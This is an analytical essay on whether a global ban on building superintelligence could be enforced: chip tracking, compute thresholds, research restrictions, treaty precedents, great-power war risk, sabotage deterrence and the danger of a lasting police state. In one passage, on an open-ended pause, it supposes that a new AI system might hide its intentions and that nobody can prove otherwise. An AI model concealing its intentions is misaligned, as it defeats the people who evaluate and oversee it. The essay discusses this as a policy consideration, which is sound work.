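A ban would be easier to enforce by tracking advanced chips than by tracking software, which is easy to copy and hide. The chips are expensive and specialised, and they come from very few places. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processors, so inspectors could track new chips by watching what leaves a handful of buildings. Some of those buildings would be in China, whose own chip industry is growing. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent inspections there. It already admits inspectors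 from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder, and the difficulty depends on how many are in one place. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. A few dozen chips in an office basement have no such signature. The table gives Scher and colleagues' figures for how long groups of chips of different sizes need to reach the upper limit, and how hard they think each group is to find.

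| Size of group, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy to find |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult, and more so below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging; the draft leaves groups this small unmonitored |

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary Brookings published after the 2023 open letter, argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower because computing power is so easy to get. This claim is wrong for the cases in the top rows of the table but roughly right for those in the bottom rows.

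Smuggling shows how much the middle rows matter. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors found 99% of 100,000 chips, the remaining thousand, assembled in one place, could reach the limit in twelve days and match the 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 in four months. But a run of 10^27 operations would take them 32 years, so controls on chips can prevent the very largest runs even though they can't prevent every prohibited one.

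Inspectors also have to know what the registered chips are doing. Training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips could serve users but not train anything large. Scher describes research on such methods as early-stage. Controls built into the chips could allow remote checks, but secure versions may take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors have to be on site.

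In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged existing models too weak to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the draft treaty could let those models run. That judgment now looks doubtful. Five months later Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already substantially speeding up work on the next generation, and models have improved a good deal since then. If they can do AI research, inspectors also have to watch how people use them, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new model. Scher and colleagues concede that this would take more invasive controls.

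For many models even that is impossible. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit and released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving them much. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Chinese hackers have already used a downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and concludes that a pause comes too late. It does come too late to prevent hacking with existing models, but a ban on building more capable ones could still have most of its intended effect.

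### How better methods erode a limit on compute

A limit on operations is a proxy for a limit on capability, and it becomes less accurate as better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^22, after five years. A limit meant to prevent that capability would have to fall by the same factor.

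Threefold a year is also Scher and colleagues' best estimate of the real rate, which they take from Ho and colleagues' 2024 measurement of past progress. The limit needed depends heavily on this rate. After five years it would have to be about 3 × 10^23 operations if the true rate is twofold, and about 3 × 10^21 if it is fivefold. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. The estimate also dates from before AI did much AI research, so the present rate may well be higher.

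Sixteen H100s now take two years to perform 10^24 operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, after five years they could produce an equally capable model in three days. A single H100 could do it in seven weeks, and a home computer with a tenth to a third of an H100's power could do it in five to sixteen months. Limited memory would slow these smaller machines further. To enforce a ban, governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

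Limiting compute alone would still slow progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, and better methods add a threefold gain, for a combined twelvefold gain each year. If the size of runs were frozen, only the threefold gain would remain, and five years' worth of progress would take about eleven years. That amounts to a long pause with an uncertain end, which is less than supporters of a ban want.

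### Restricting research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Each country would set up an agency to enforce the rules at home. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work in the restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

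Scher and colleagues argue that this is manageable because, by their estimate, the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. There is also some legal precedent, since American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, since 1946. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

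Deterring nearly everyone may not be enough, because the ban also has to greatly slow progress in training methods for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model would take 10^27 operations with present methods, a thousand times what sixteen unmonitored H100s can do in two years. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, that margin would disappear in a little over six years. For it to last fifty years, efficiency would have to grow by less than about 15% a year, which is about an eighth as many doublings per year as now. Progress would certainly slow without money, conferences and careers, but whether it would slow that much is a guess, since there is no comparable case to measure.

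The ban on research is also the hardest part of the treaty to check. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme with many researchers and chips, but a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers could go unnoticed for years. Scher considers verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

### What the precedents support

There is a precedent for permanent international inspection of an industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The treaty's effect on the number of nuclear powers is more disputed. The Washington Free Beacon counts five when the treaty was ratified and four more since, though Israel probably had a weapon already, which would make it three more. It credits American power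 for other countries' restraint, since allies under US protection had less need of a bomb. That may be largely true, but advocates of an AI ban also want great powers to back their treaty.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is less comforting because a treaty against superintelligence would have to meet a stricter standard. About ten countries have nuclear weapons and many more could have built them, which is a good result for arms control. But Scher and colleagues say such a treaty can't allow even one breach. If there were four breaches in half a century, each with an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34%.

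The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was less successful. The Soviet Union signed it but kept developing biological weapons in secret. The convention had no inspectors, which supports the draft's emphasis on verification, but inspectors might not have found much. A weapons laboratory looks like a medical one and needs no power line of its own. Large data centres resemble nuclear plants, which are big, rare and easy to trace. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because it needs only a few specialists and ordinary equipment and is easy to explain innocently. Success in inspecting data centres therefore tells us little about whether inspectors could detect banned research on algorithms.

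Governments have sometimes left limits out of treaties because they couldn't verify them. The 1963 test-ban treaty permitted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A first AI treaty that followed this pattern would cover large data centres but not algorithms, and better algorithms would then gradually weaken it.

Both sides cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues argue that it shows powers will accept limits below what they already have, since the signatories scrapped dozens of warships. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites both it and the Biological Weapons Convention to warn that harmless talks can end in harmful limits. The naval limits held for over a decade, then lapsed after Japan, which no longer wanted them, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

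The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is the usual example of a global ban that worked. Scher notes that the market for those chemicals was only about $10 billion a year, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Annual sales and a company's value aren't directly comparable, and Scher's own rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas an AI company barred from building better models has no obvious substitute to sell.

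Other technologies have stalled without a treaty. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were no longer profitable, and no American reactor begun after 1978 came into service until 2023. Research slowed in other countries too, and the plants they build today use reactor types from before 1970. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept even research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, close to zero, though no law explicitly forbids it. Western countries almost never allow trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. When a Chinese researcher edited the genes of human embryos, China arrested him, and no one has openly done the same since.

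None of these cases depended on a police state. Innovation depends on a few places with the right people, money and laws, and it doesn't automatically move abroad when regulation crushes one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think America regulates most things far too tightly, similarly argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a country that licenses hairdressers can surely regulate superintelligence.

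These cases are good evidence that a profitable technology can sometimes be stopped, but weaker evidence that a global ban on AI would hold. Power companies could burn coal and gas instead of uranium, and no government feared that a neighbour's reactors would let that neighbour dominate the world. It also did little harm if one country carried on. Most of these halts have lasted about fifty years at best, so they are some evidence about the next half-century but very little about the next thousand years.

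### Whether governments would comply

Amodei made the sceptics' case in January 2026, arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stops, others will build it almost as fast. If all the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the potential gains are enormous and no deal could be meaningfully enforced. He prefers to deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment, and to use the resulting lead to work on safety.

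That preference is in tension with the claim about enforcement. Amodei says that chip export controls "appear to mostly just work", and they rely on the same few suppliers as the draft treaty. If Western governments can keep chips from China, some means of controlling chips already exist. Unlike export controls, though, inspecting Chinese data centres requires China's consent. Amodei's position has also shifted. By September he was proposing that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

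The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a harsher version of the argument, that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It argues that American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not, and it cites Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as earlier cases of cheating. This is a strong objection to a treaty built on promises. The draft was written on the assumption that each side expects the other to cheat, so it provides for inspectors and asylum for whistleblowers. But because the legal systems would still differ, a whistleblower in a secret Chinese programme would run far greater risks than one in California, and American officials would have to rely more on spies and satellites.

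In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments will not cheat once they understand the danger, because nobody wins a race to build something that kills everyone. They admit that a state might take the gamble if its leaders thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But 5% is the median answer that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, so by their account a leader who believed the typical researcher might cheat. Their reply works only if governments come to think the risk is much higher than most researchers do, or if the countries that do think so can frighten the others into complying.

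Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, want a deal but doubt that it will be a treaty. Their firm, Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators, who did not expect a treaty between the United States and China as things stand. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt doesn't exist yet. Presidents can make agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but their successors can drop them just as easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018. In July 2026, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, Harris had said that a treaty with China would probably have to be on the table. This is compatible with calling a treaty a non-starter, since it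 could be both necessary and unachievable.

The brothers expect a disaster to change the politics. In one of their scenarios, an AI incident cuts power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping negotiate directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives some precedent for this. American and Soviet negotiators made no substantive progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months. China never went through such a crisis and remains sceptical of arms control.

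A ban becomes harder to enforce each year that governments wait for a disaster, because chips spread, methods improve, and models become more useful for AI research. Governments that want the option of a ban therefore have to prepare before they decide to impose one. MIRI proposes starting with shared information and advance notice of large training runs, then joint tests of verification, and only then binding limits. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution with settled authority to evaluate the most advanced models, and expects the process to take at least one or two years without producing a single arms-control treaty.

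If a ban takes effect and later fails, the result depends on who is building AI when it fails. Suppose the ban collapses after twenty years, and use the earlier illustrative figures of a 0.2% baseline risk each year and a 30% risk from AI if it is built today. If safety work has removed a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, and careful developers then build advanced AI, the total chance of catastrophe is about 7%, compared with 18% for a ban that lasts the whole century. If a secret programme builds it without using that safety work, the chance is about 33%, slightly worse than building at once. The 7% figure also assumes that safety researchers can keep making progress at that rate for two decades under a treaty that stops them from training more capable models to study.

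## Estimating the danger of great-power war

A country that stops developing AI while its rival continues may end up weaker, and a global ban may need to be backed by threats of force. Advocates of rapid AI development conclude that a halt would make war between great powers, the world's strongest states, more likely. But a race to build advanced AI could also start such a war, and great powers fought each other long before computers existed. To judge how a halt would change the risk, we first need to estimate how often such wars would occur without advanced AI.

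### The rate without advanced AI

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, according to *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. That amounts to a 2% chance of war each year. At that rate, the chance of going eighty years without one is about 20%. The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Second World War, so either the world has been lucky or the risk has fallen.

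There are good reasons why the danger of great-power war might have fallen. Nuclear weapons make war between their owners close to suicidal, trade makes it more expensive, and about half of all countries are now democracies, which almost never fight one another. Nuclear deterrence probably explains the most, since the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war even though the Soviet Union was not a democracy. But deterrence came close to failing during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The spy plane's pilot corrected course before the fighters met.

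In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether the long peace is more than luck, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars (more than about 26,600 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average until 1939 and every 12.8 years after that. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changes, and 62% of them contained a period at least as calm as the one since 1940. The present calm would have to last about another century to be statistically significant.

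This doesn't show that the risk is constant. A test that needs another century of data to detect a decline would probably miss one that has already happened, and Clauset rules out only a dramatic change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) models the whole range of battle deaths, not only the largest wars, and finds that wars most likely became less deadly around 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also finds a change around 1950, as well as around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. But the political scientist Bear Braumoeller told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that two centuries of data show no downward trend in how often wars happen or how deadly they are, except that fewer conflicts started after the Cold War.

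We can use the record to estimate the risk without settling this dispute. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk is still 2% a year and that it fell to 0.4% after 1945. Eighty years of peace had a 20% chance in the first case and a 73% chance in the second, so the odds shift to almost four to one in favour of the lower rate. Weighting the two possibilities by these odds gives about a 19% chance of war over the next thirty years, equivalent to a steady risk of 0.7% a year. 80,000 Hours makes a similar adjustment and gets a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100, or about 0.8% a year. Its overall judgement, which also takes account of current tensions and AI, is higher, at one chance in three before 2050.

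Forecasters gave comparable figures in 2023. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a third world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050 at 20%, and one aggregated forecast put the chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17%. These forecasts are old, and they can't tell us the risk in a world without advanced AI, because the forecasters knew that AI was advancing and may already have included the danger of an AI race. The historical rate doesn't have this problem, but most of the history predates nuclear weapons.

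Clauset's constant-risk model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War, or just under 0.6% a year. That is close to the adjusted figures above, but those cover great-power wars of any size, while Clauset's covers only wars this deadly, between any states.

### From a rate to a difference

If the chance of a great-power war is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one over thirty years is 14%. At 0.6% a year, it is 16.5%. If a halt raised the annual chance from 0.5% to 0.6%, it would add 2.5 percentage points to a thirty-year risk that would have been 14% anyway.

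Most wars, even between great powers, would not be existential catastrophes. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that war itself seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%. Dividing this by the 45% chance of a great-power war implies that between 0.1% and 4% of such wars would cause that damage.

The range is wide because no war has come anywhere near that size. Braumoeller fitted a curve to past wars and extended it, which gave any one war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. With fifty wars in a century, that adds up to 1.5%. 80,000 Hours considers this too high, since such a war would have to be more than a hundred times larger than the Second World War and leaders would have every reason to stop it. But the curve counts only battle deaths, which leaves out most of the people who died in the Second World War. *Escalation dynamics and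 the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) finds that civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further, which is another reason not to dismiss the danger. However, its yearly data include only 22 conflicts between states, too few to support firm conclusions about the most extreme cases.

The table multiplies the chance of war by the low and high shares.

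| Yearly chance of great-power war | Chance over thirty years | Existential catastrophe if 0.1% of wars cause one | Existential catastrophe if 4% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 14.0% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.6% | 16.5% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 45.5% | 0.05% | 1.8% |

Even at the high share, raising the annual chance of war from 0.5% to 0.6% for thirty years adds only about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. A two-year pause that raised the chance by the same amount while it lasted would add less than 0.01 points, whereas the pause in the earlier worked example reduced AI risk by 1.9 points. If a halt made war certain, it would add about 3.4 points, which is less than the 5% that the typical AI researcher gives for AI risk.

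The same figures limit how much of the baseline risk can come from war. A 2% chance by 2100 is about 0.03% a year, roughly an eighth of the 0.2% used in the worked examples, so anyone who defends that baseline has to attribute most of it to sources other than war.

These results understate the importance of war in some ways. The 80,000 Hours estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as a tense rivalry that drives secret bioweapons programmes (as it did in the Soviet Union) or careless AI development. New weapons could also raise the share of wars that end in catastrophe. And a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a disaster for people alive today, whether or not humanity recovered.

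### How a halt could make war more likely

If the United States halted AI development alone, China could gain a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner made the best-known early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that democracies needed a long enough lead to leave time for safety work.

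Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case by describing two possible worlds. In the better one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China can't match a 2028 model until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese developers stay within a few months of the lead by using smuggled chips, data centres in other countries and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China then makes up the remaining difference by adopting AI faster, including in its armed forces. Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter aggression and give companies time for safety tests that they might skip in a close race.

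Anthropic stands to profit from holding back its Chinese competitors, but its figures on chips do support the claim that a lead is possible. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The claim that a lead would keep the peace has much less support. A country that sees its rival pulling ahead may prefer to fight while it still can. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that believed this would have little to lose by fighting. A two-year lead would frighten that government more than a two-month one, but would also leave it with weaker means of attack.

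It is also unclear how much a lead in AI would matter in a war between nuclear powers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon, writing alongside Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that even a vast advantage in AI would not make it safe to invade a country that can destroy some of the invader's cities. To disarm such a country, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, without a realistic test. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, choose its plan of attack by tossing a coin, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are less sure that a nuclear deterrent would keep a country safe. They worry less about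 any single weapon than about a state that can invent and field new weapons much faster than anyone can counter them.

Fearon's argument is persuasive when applied to conquering a nuclear power, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to get through. If the argument is right, the United States could fall well behind in AI without facing invasion. But it doesn't cover Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. If the United States alone halted AI development, it could still raise the chance of war by making China more confident of winning in Taiwan.

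Under a global ban, countries would no longer fear being the only one to stop, but they would worry that their rivals were cheating. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a moratorium to fail for this reason, and argue that it would need force to back it. A secret project could give its owner the advantage that the others had agreed to give up, so even weak evidence of one could start a crisis.

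The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty keeps military strikes as a last resort. Strikes against a small country might stay limited, but strikes between the United States and China could start the war that most people would want a treaty to prevent, and each government would know this when it judged the other's threats. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, accepts threats of force in extreme cases but would tie them to clear safety standards. Countries would then know in advance what could provoke an attack. That should reduce misunderstandings, but it doesn't make a threat against a nuclear power much easier to believe.

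A halt would also prolong the period before advanced AI arrives, which the political scientist Sarah Kreps considers the most dangerous. In that period no government knows how far its rivals have got, and each tends to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the early nuclear years. Kreps therefore favours moving fast, provided governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, records of computing power and similar signs.

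That condition weakens the argument against a verified ban, because inspectors in every large data centre would let governments see more than they can during a race. The argument is stronger against a halt without inspections. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the same as advanced AI) was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many developers now believe, faster development would shorten the wait by less.

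### How a race could make war more likely

A race makes each side afraid of being overtaken. According to 80,000 Hours, a country that expects its rival to gain a large economic and military advantage may attack before that happens, or cut corners on safety to gain that advantage first. This is a commitment problem, because the weaker country cannot hold the stronger one to a promise not to abuse its future power. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

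In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash judge that governments are unlikely, in absolute terms, to go to war over AI. They find that a country is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This complicates the case for a democratic lead, because the winner of the race would still have to decide what to do about everyone else's AI projects.

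The danger of war depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on what AI can do. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, notes that leaders act on what they expect the technology to do, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the work on preventive attack that officials who learn how powerful AI may become could also become more willing to go to war over it. Advocates of a global ban face the same difficulty because they need governments to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. If governments come to believe this but fail to agree on a ban, some may see a reason to bomb their rivals' data centres.

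A race also speeds up the development of weapons. An AI system that could find or disable a rival's nuclear forces would threaten the deterrence that has probably kept the peace since 1945. Fearon doubts that anyone could rely on such a system, but he expects that states would build more weapons and take more risks to restore their deterrent if they feared a rival had one. AI also speeds up war, leaving less time to stop an accidental clash from escalating. Anthropic notes that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and expects that a state could deploy a new model's military capabilities within weeks.

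Competition encourages carelessness too. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow them to relax their safeguards if others do, and that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, when they might once have had months. Brundage expects the same habits to spread to military uses, where mistakes can start international crises. The companies are also far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country that slows its rivals with chip controls may therefore not keep a long lead, because they could suddenly steal its best model.

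Halting advanced AI development would reduce some of these dangers, but the United States and China would still be rivals. Border disputes, nuclear arsenals and tensions over Taiwan don't depend on AI, and both countries would go on developing other weapons.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose managing the rivalry through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it. Other powers would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres, which are hard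 to hide. The threat of sabotage would give governments less reason to start such a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM threatens to destroy an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. The main line that states should not cross is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. To prevent misunderstandings, states would explain in advance how they would respond to each step, avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing to seek dominance, and gradually add inspections.

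Critics doubt that this would be stable. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, the most important objections are these:

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state with poor information might attack too early. They also argue that the threat may not deter, because a country that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged.
- David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react.
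- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage at all, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years, and that the threat is useful even if it only slows a rival down. They attribute the danger of an early attack to the race itself, since states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine for it. This is a fair point, and someone who objects that a ban might lead to strikes on data centres has to count the same strikes under a race, where no treaty defines what would provoke them. But Hendrycks and Khoja don't show that announcing the threats makes attacks less likely. That depends on whether each side can tell ordinary progress from a forbidden recursion. AI already does part of the leading companies' research, so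 the change to fully autonomous work may be hard to see from outside.

The proposal also gets weaker as technology improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that sabotage does little to stop advances in chips and algorithms, which make each new project easier. If AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles are the only way left to stop them, and the deterrent becomes dangerously unstable. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security, since thieves and hostile states could otherwise steal their models.

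Other researchers would rather make the situation less threatening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. These measures would be useful with or without a halt, so the peace they bring shouldn't count in favour of only one option.

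### Whether advanced AI would prevent war

Bostrom hopes that aligned superintelligence might help governments avoid war. How it might do so depends on why leaders go to war. The economist Chris Blattman, whose list 80,000 Hours uses, gives five reasons. Leaders may not suffer the war's harms themselves, may want something intangible such as glory or revenge, may be uncertain of a rival's strength, may misjudge the rival, or may not trust it to keep a bargain once it grows stronger.

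AI could do most to reduce uncertainty and misjudgement. Kreps imagines AGI systems that simulate a crisis before leaders act, for example by estimating the economic damage from sanctions or how a blockade might escalate. If rival governments tested their plans with comparable methods, their forecasts might agree closely enough to prevent some mistakes. They would not need to share their secrets or build a common system.

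Fearon argues that no AI could predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because that depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. Better probabilities would still be useful, but governments would also use the same systems to bluff. Kreps concedes that China might see more advantage in secrecy. An error early in a chain of automated advice could make a crisis worse.

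Distrust of a rival's future behaviour is harder to remove. AI could help inspectors check agreements, as Brundage suggests, which would make promises easier to trust. But advanced AI could also shift the balance of power faster than any earlier technology, which would make bargains harder to keep. Better analysis would do little to restrain a leader who wants glory or who can send other people to die. A country with overwhelming superiority might suppress war altogether, but peace would then depend on its goodwill.

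Advanced AI can bring these benefits only once it exists, and a race to build it adds danger before then. Suppose a halt keeps the risk of great-power war at 0.6% a year for thirty years, which gives a 16.5% chance of war over the whole period. Suppose that without a halt there is a tense race for five years, after which advanced AI cuts the risk to 0.25% a year for the remaining twenty-five. If the yearly risk during the race is 2%, the chance of war over the thirty years is 15%, slightly lower than with a halt. If it is 3%, the chance is 19%. The two options are equally dangerous when the yearly risk during the race is about 2.3%, only a little above the long-run historical rate.

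The surveys and historical records can't show which side of that line the race falls on. If advanced AI brings no lasting peace and the later risk stays at 0.5% a year, the race would be more dangerous at anything above about 1.1%.

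## Estimating the danger of lasting totalitarian rule

A great-power war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but totalitarian rule could do more lasting damage if nobody could ever end it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024) describes a totalitarian state as one that forces its whole population into complete subservience through surveillance, violence and an official ideology. Such rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it also covered most of the world and were impossible to undo.

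No regime has met all three conditions. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people, but they ruled one country for four years. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people. Communist governments ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s, but the two largest were rivals. The Kim family has held North Korea for more than 75 years without extending its rule beyond the country.

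A totalitarian regime wouldn't have to last forever to be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's test of whether humanity could still fulfil its potential once the regime ended. A dystopia that lasted until some outside force destroyed humanity would be an existential catastrophe by this test. A few centuries of tyranny followed by a full recovery would be a dark age, terrible for everyone who lived through it, but not an existential catastrophe.

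The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived by accident or by nature. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule. Stalin and Mao died in office, and their successors killed far fewer people. Caplan thinks the successors loosened control partly because they could see how much better people lived in freer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours, which removes two of the main reasons such regimes have fallen or softened.

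### From an endless ban to a police state

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize gave the fullest argument that a ban could lead to such a government, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). The argument applies only to a ban that lasts for decades, but Barnett thought such a ban quite possible. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause could grow in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system isn't hiding its intentions, and because the compute overhang makes ending a pause look more dangerous the longer it lasts.

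Meanwhile, training is getting cheaper. Barnett infers from an estimate of how much calculation a human brain does that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The draft treaty sets its upper limit at the same number. GPT-4 took more than ten times as many operations and still fell short of human ability, so the estimate is a guess about what better methods might achieve.

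If training advanced AI became cheap, preventing it would require wider surveillance. Better training methods come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so Barnett expects that stopping their development would take a worldwide monitoring system and a police force that suppresses what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

Barnett concludes that a long AI ban would probably also need a world government, and that setting one up might mean war with countries that refused to join. Barnett thinks a country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, though the reward for not cooperating is far smaller there.

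Barnett is least confident about the last step, lock-in. He notes that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification, and suggests that a totalitarian culture could similarly outlive the ban that created it. Over centuries, people might come to see a lack of technical progress as natural. But he doesn't consider such a permanent halt particularly plausible. He says he is uncertain even about his main claim, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would need a global police state. He also accepts that a police state would be preferable if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

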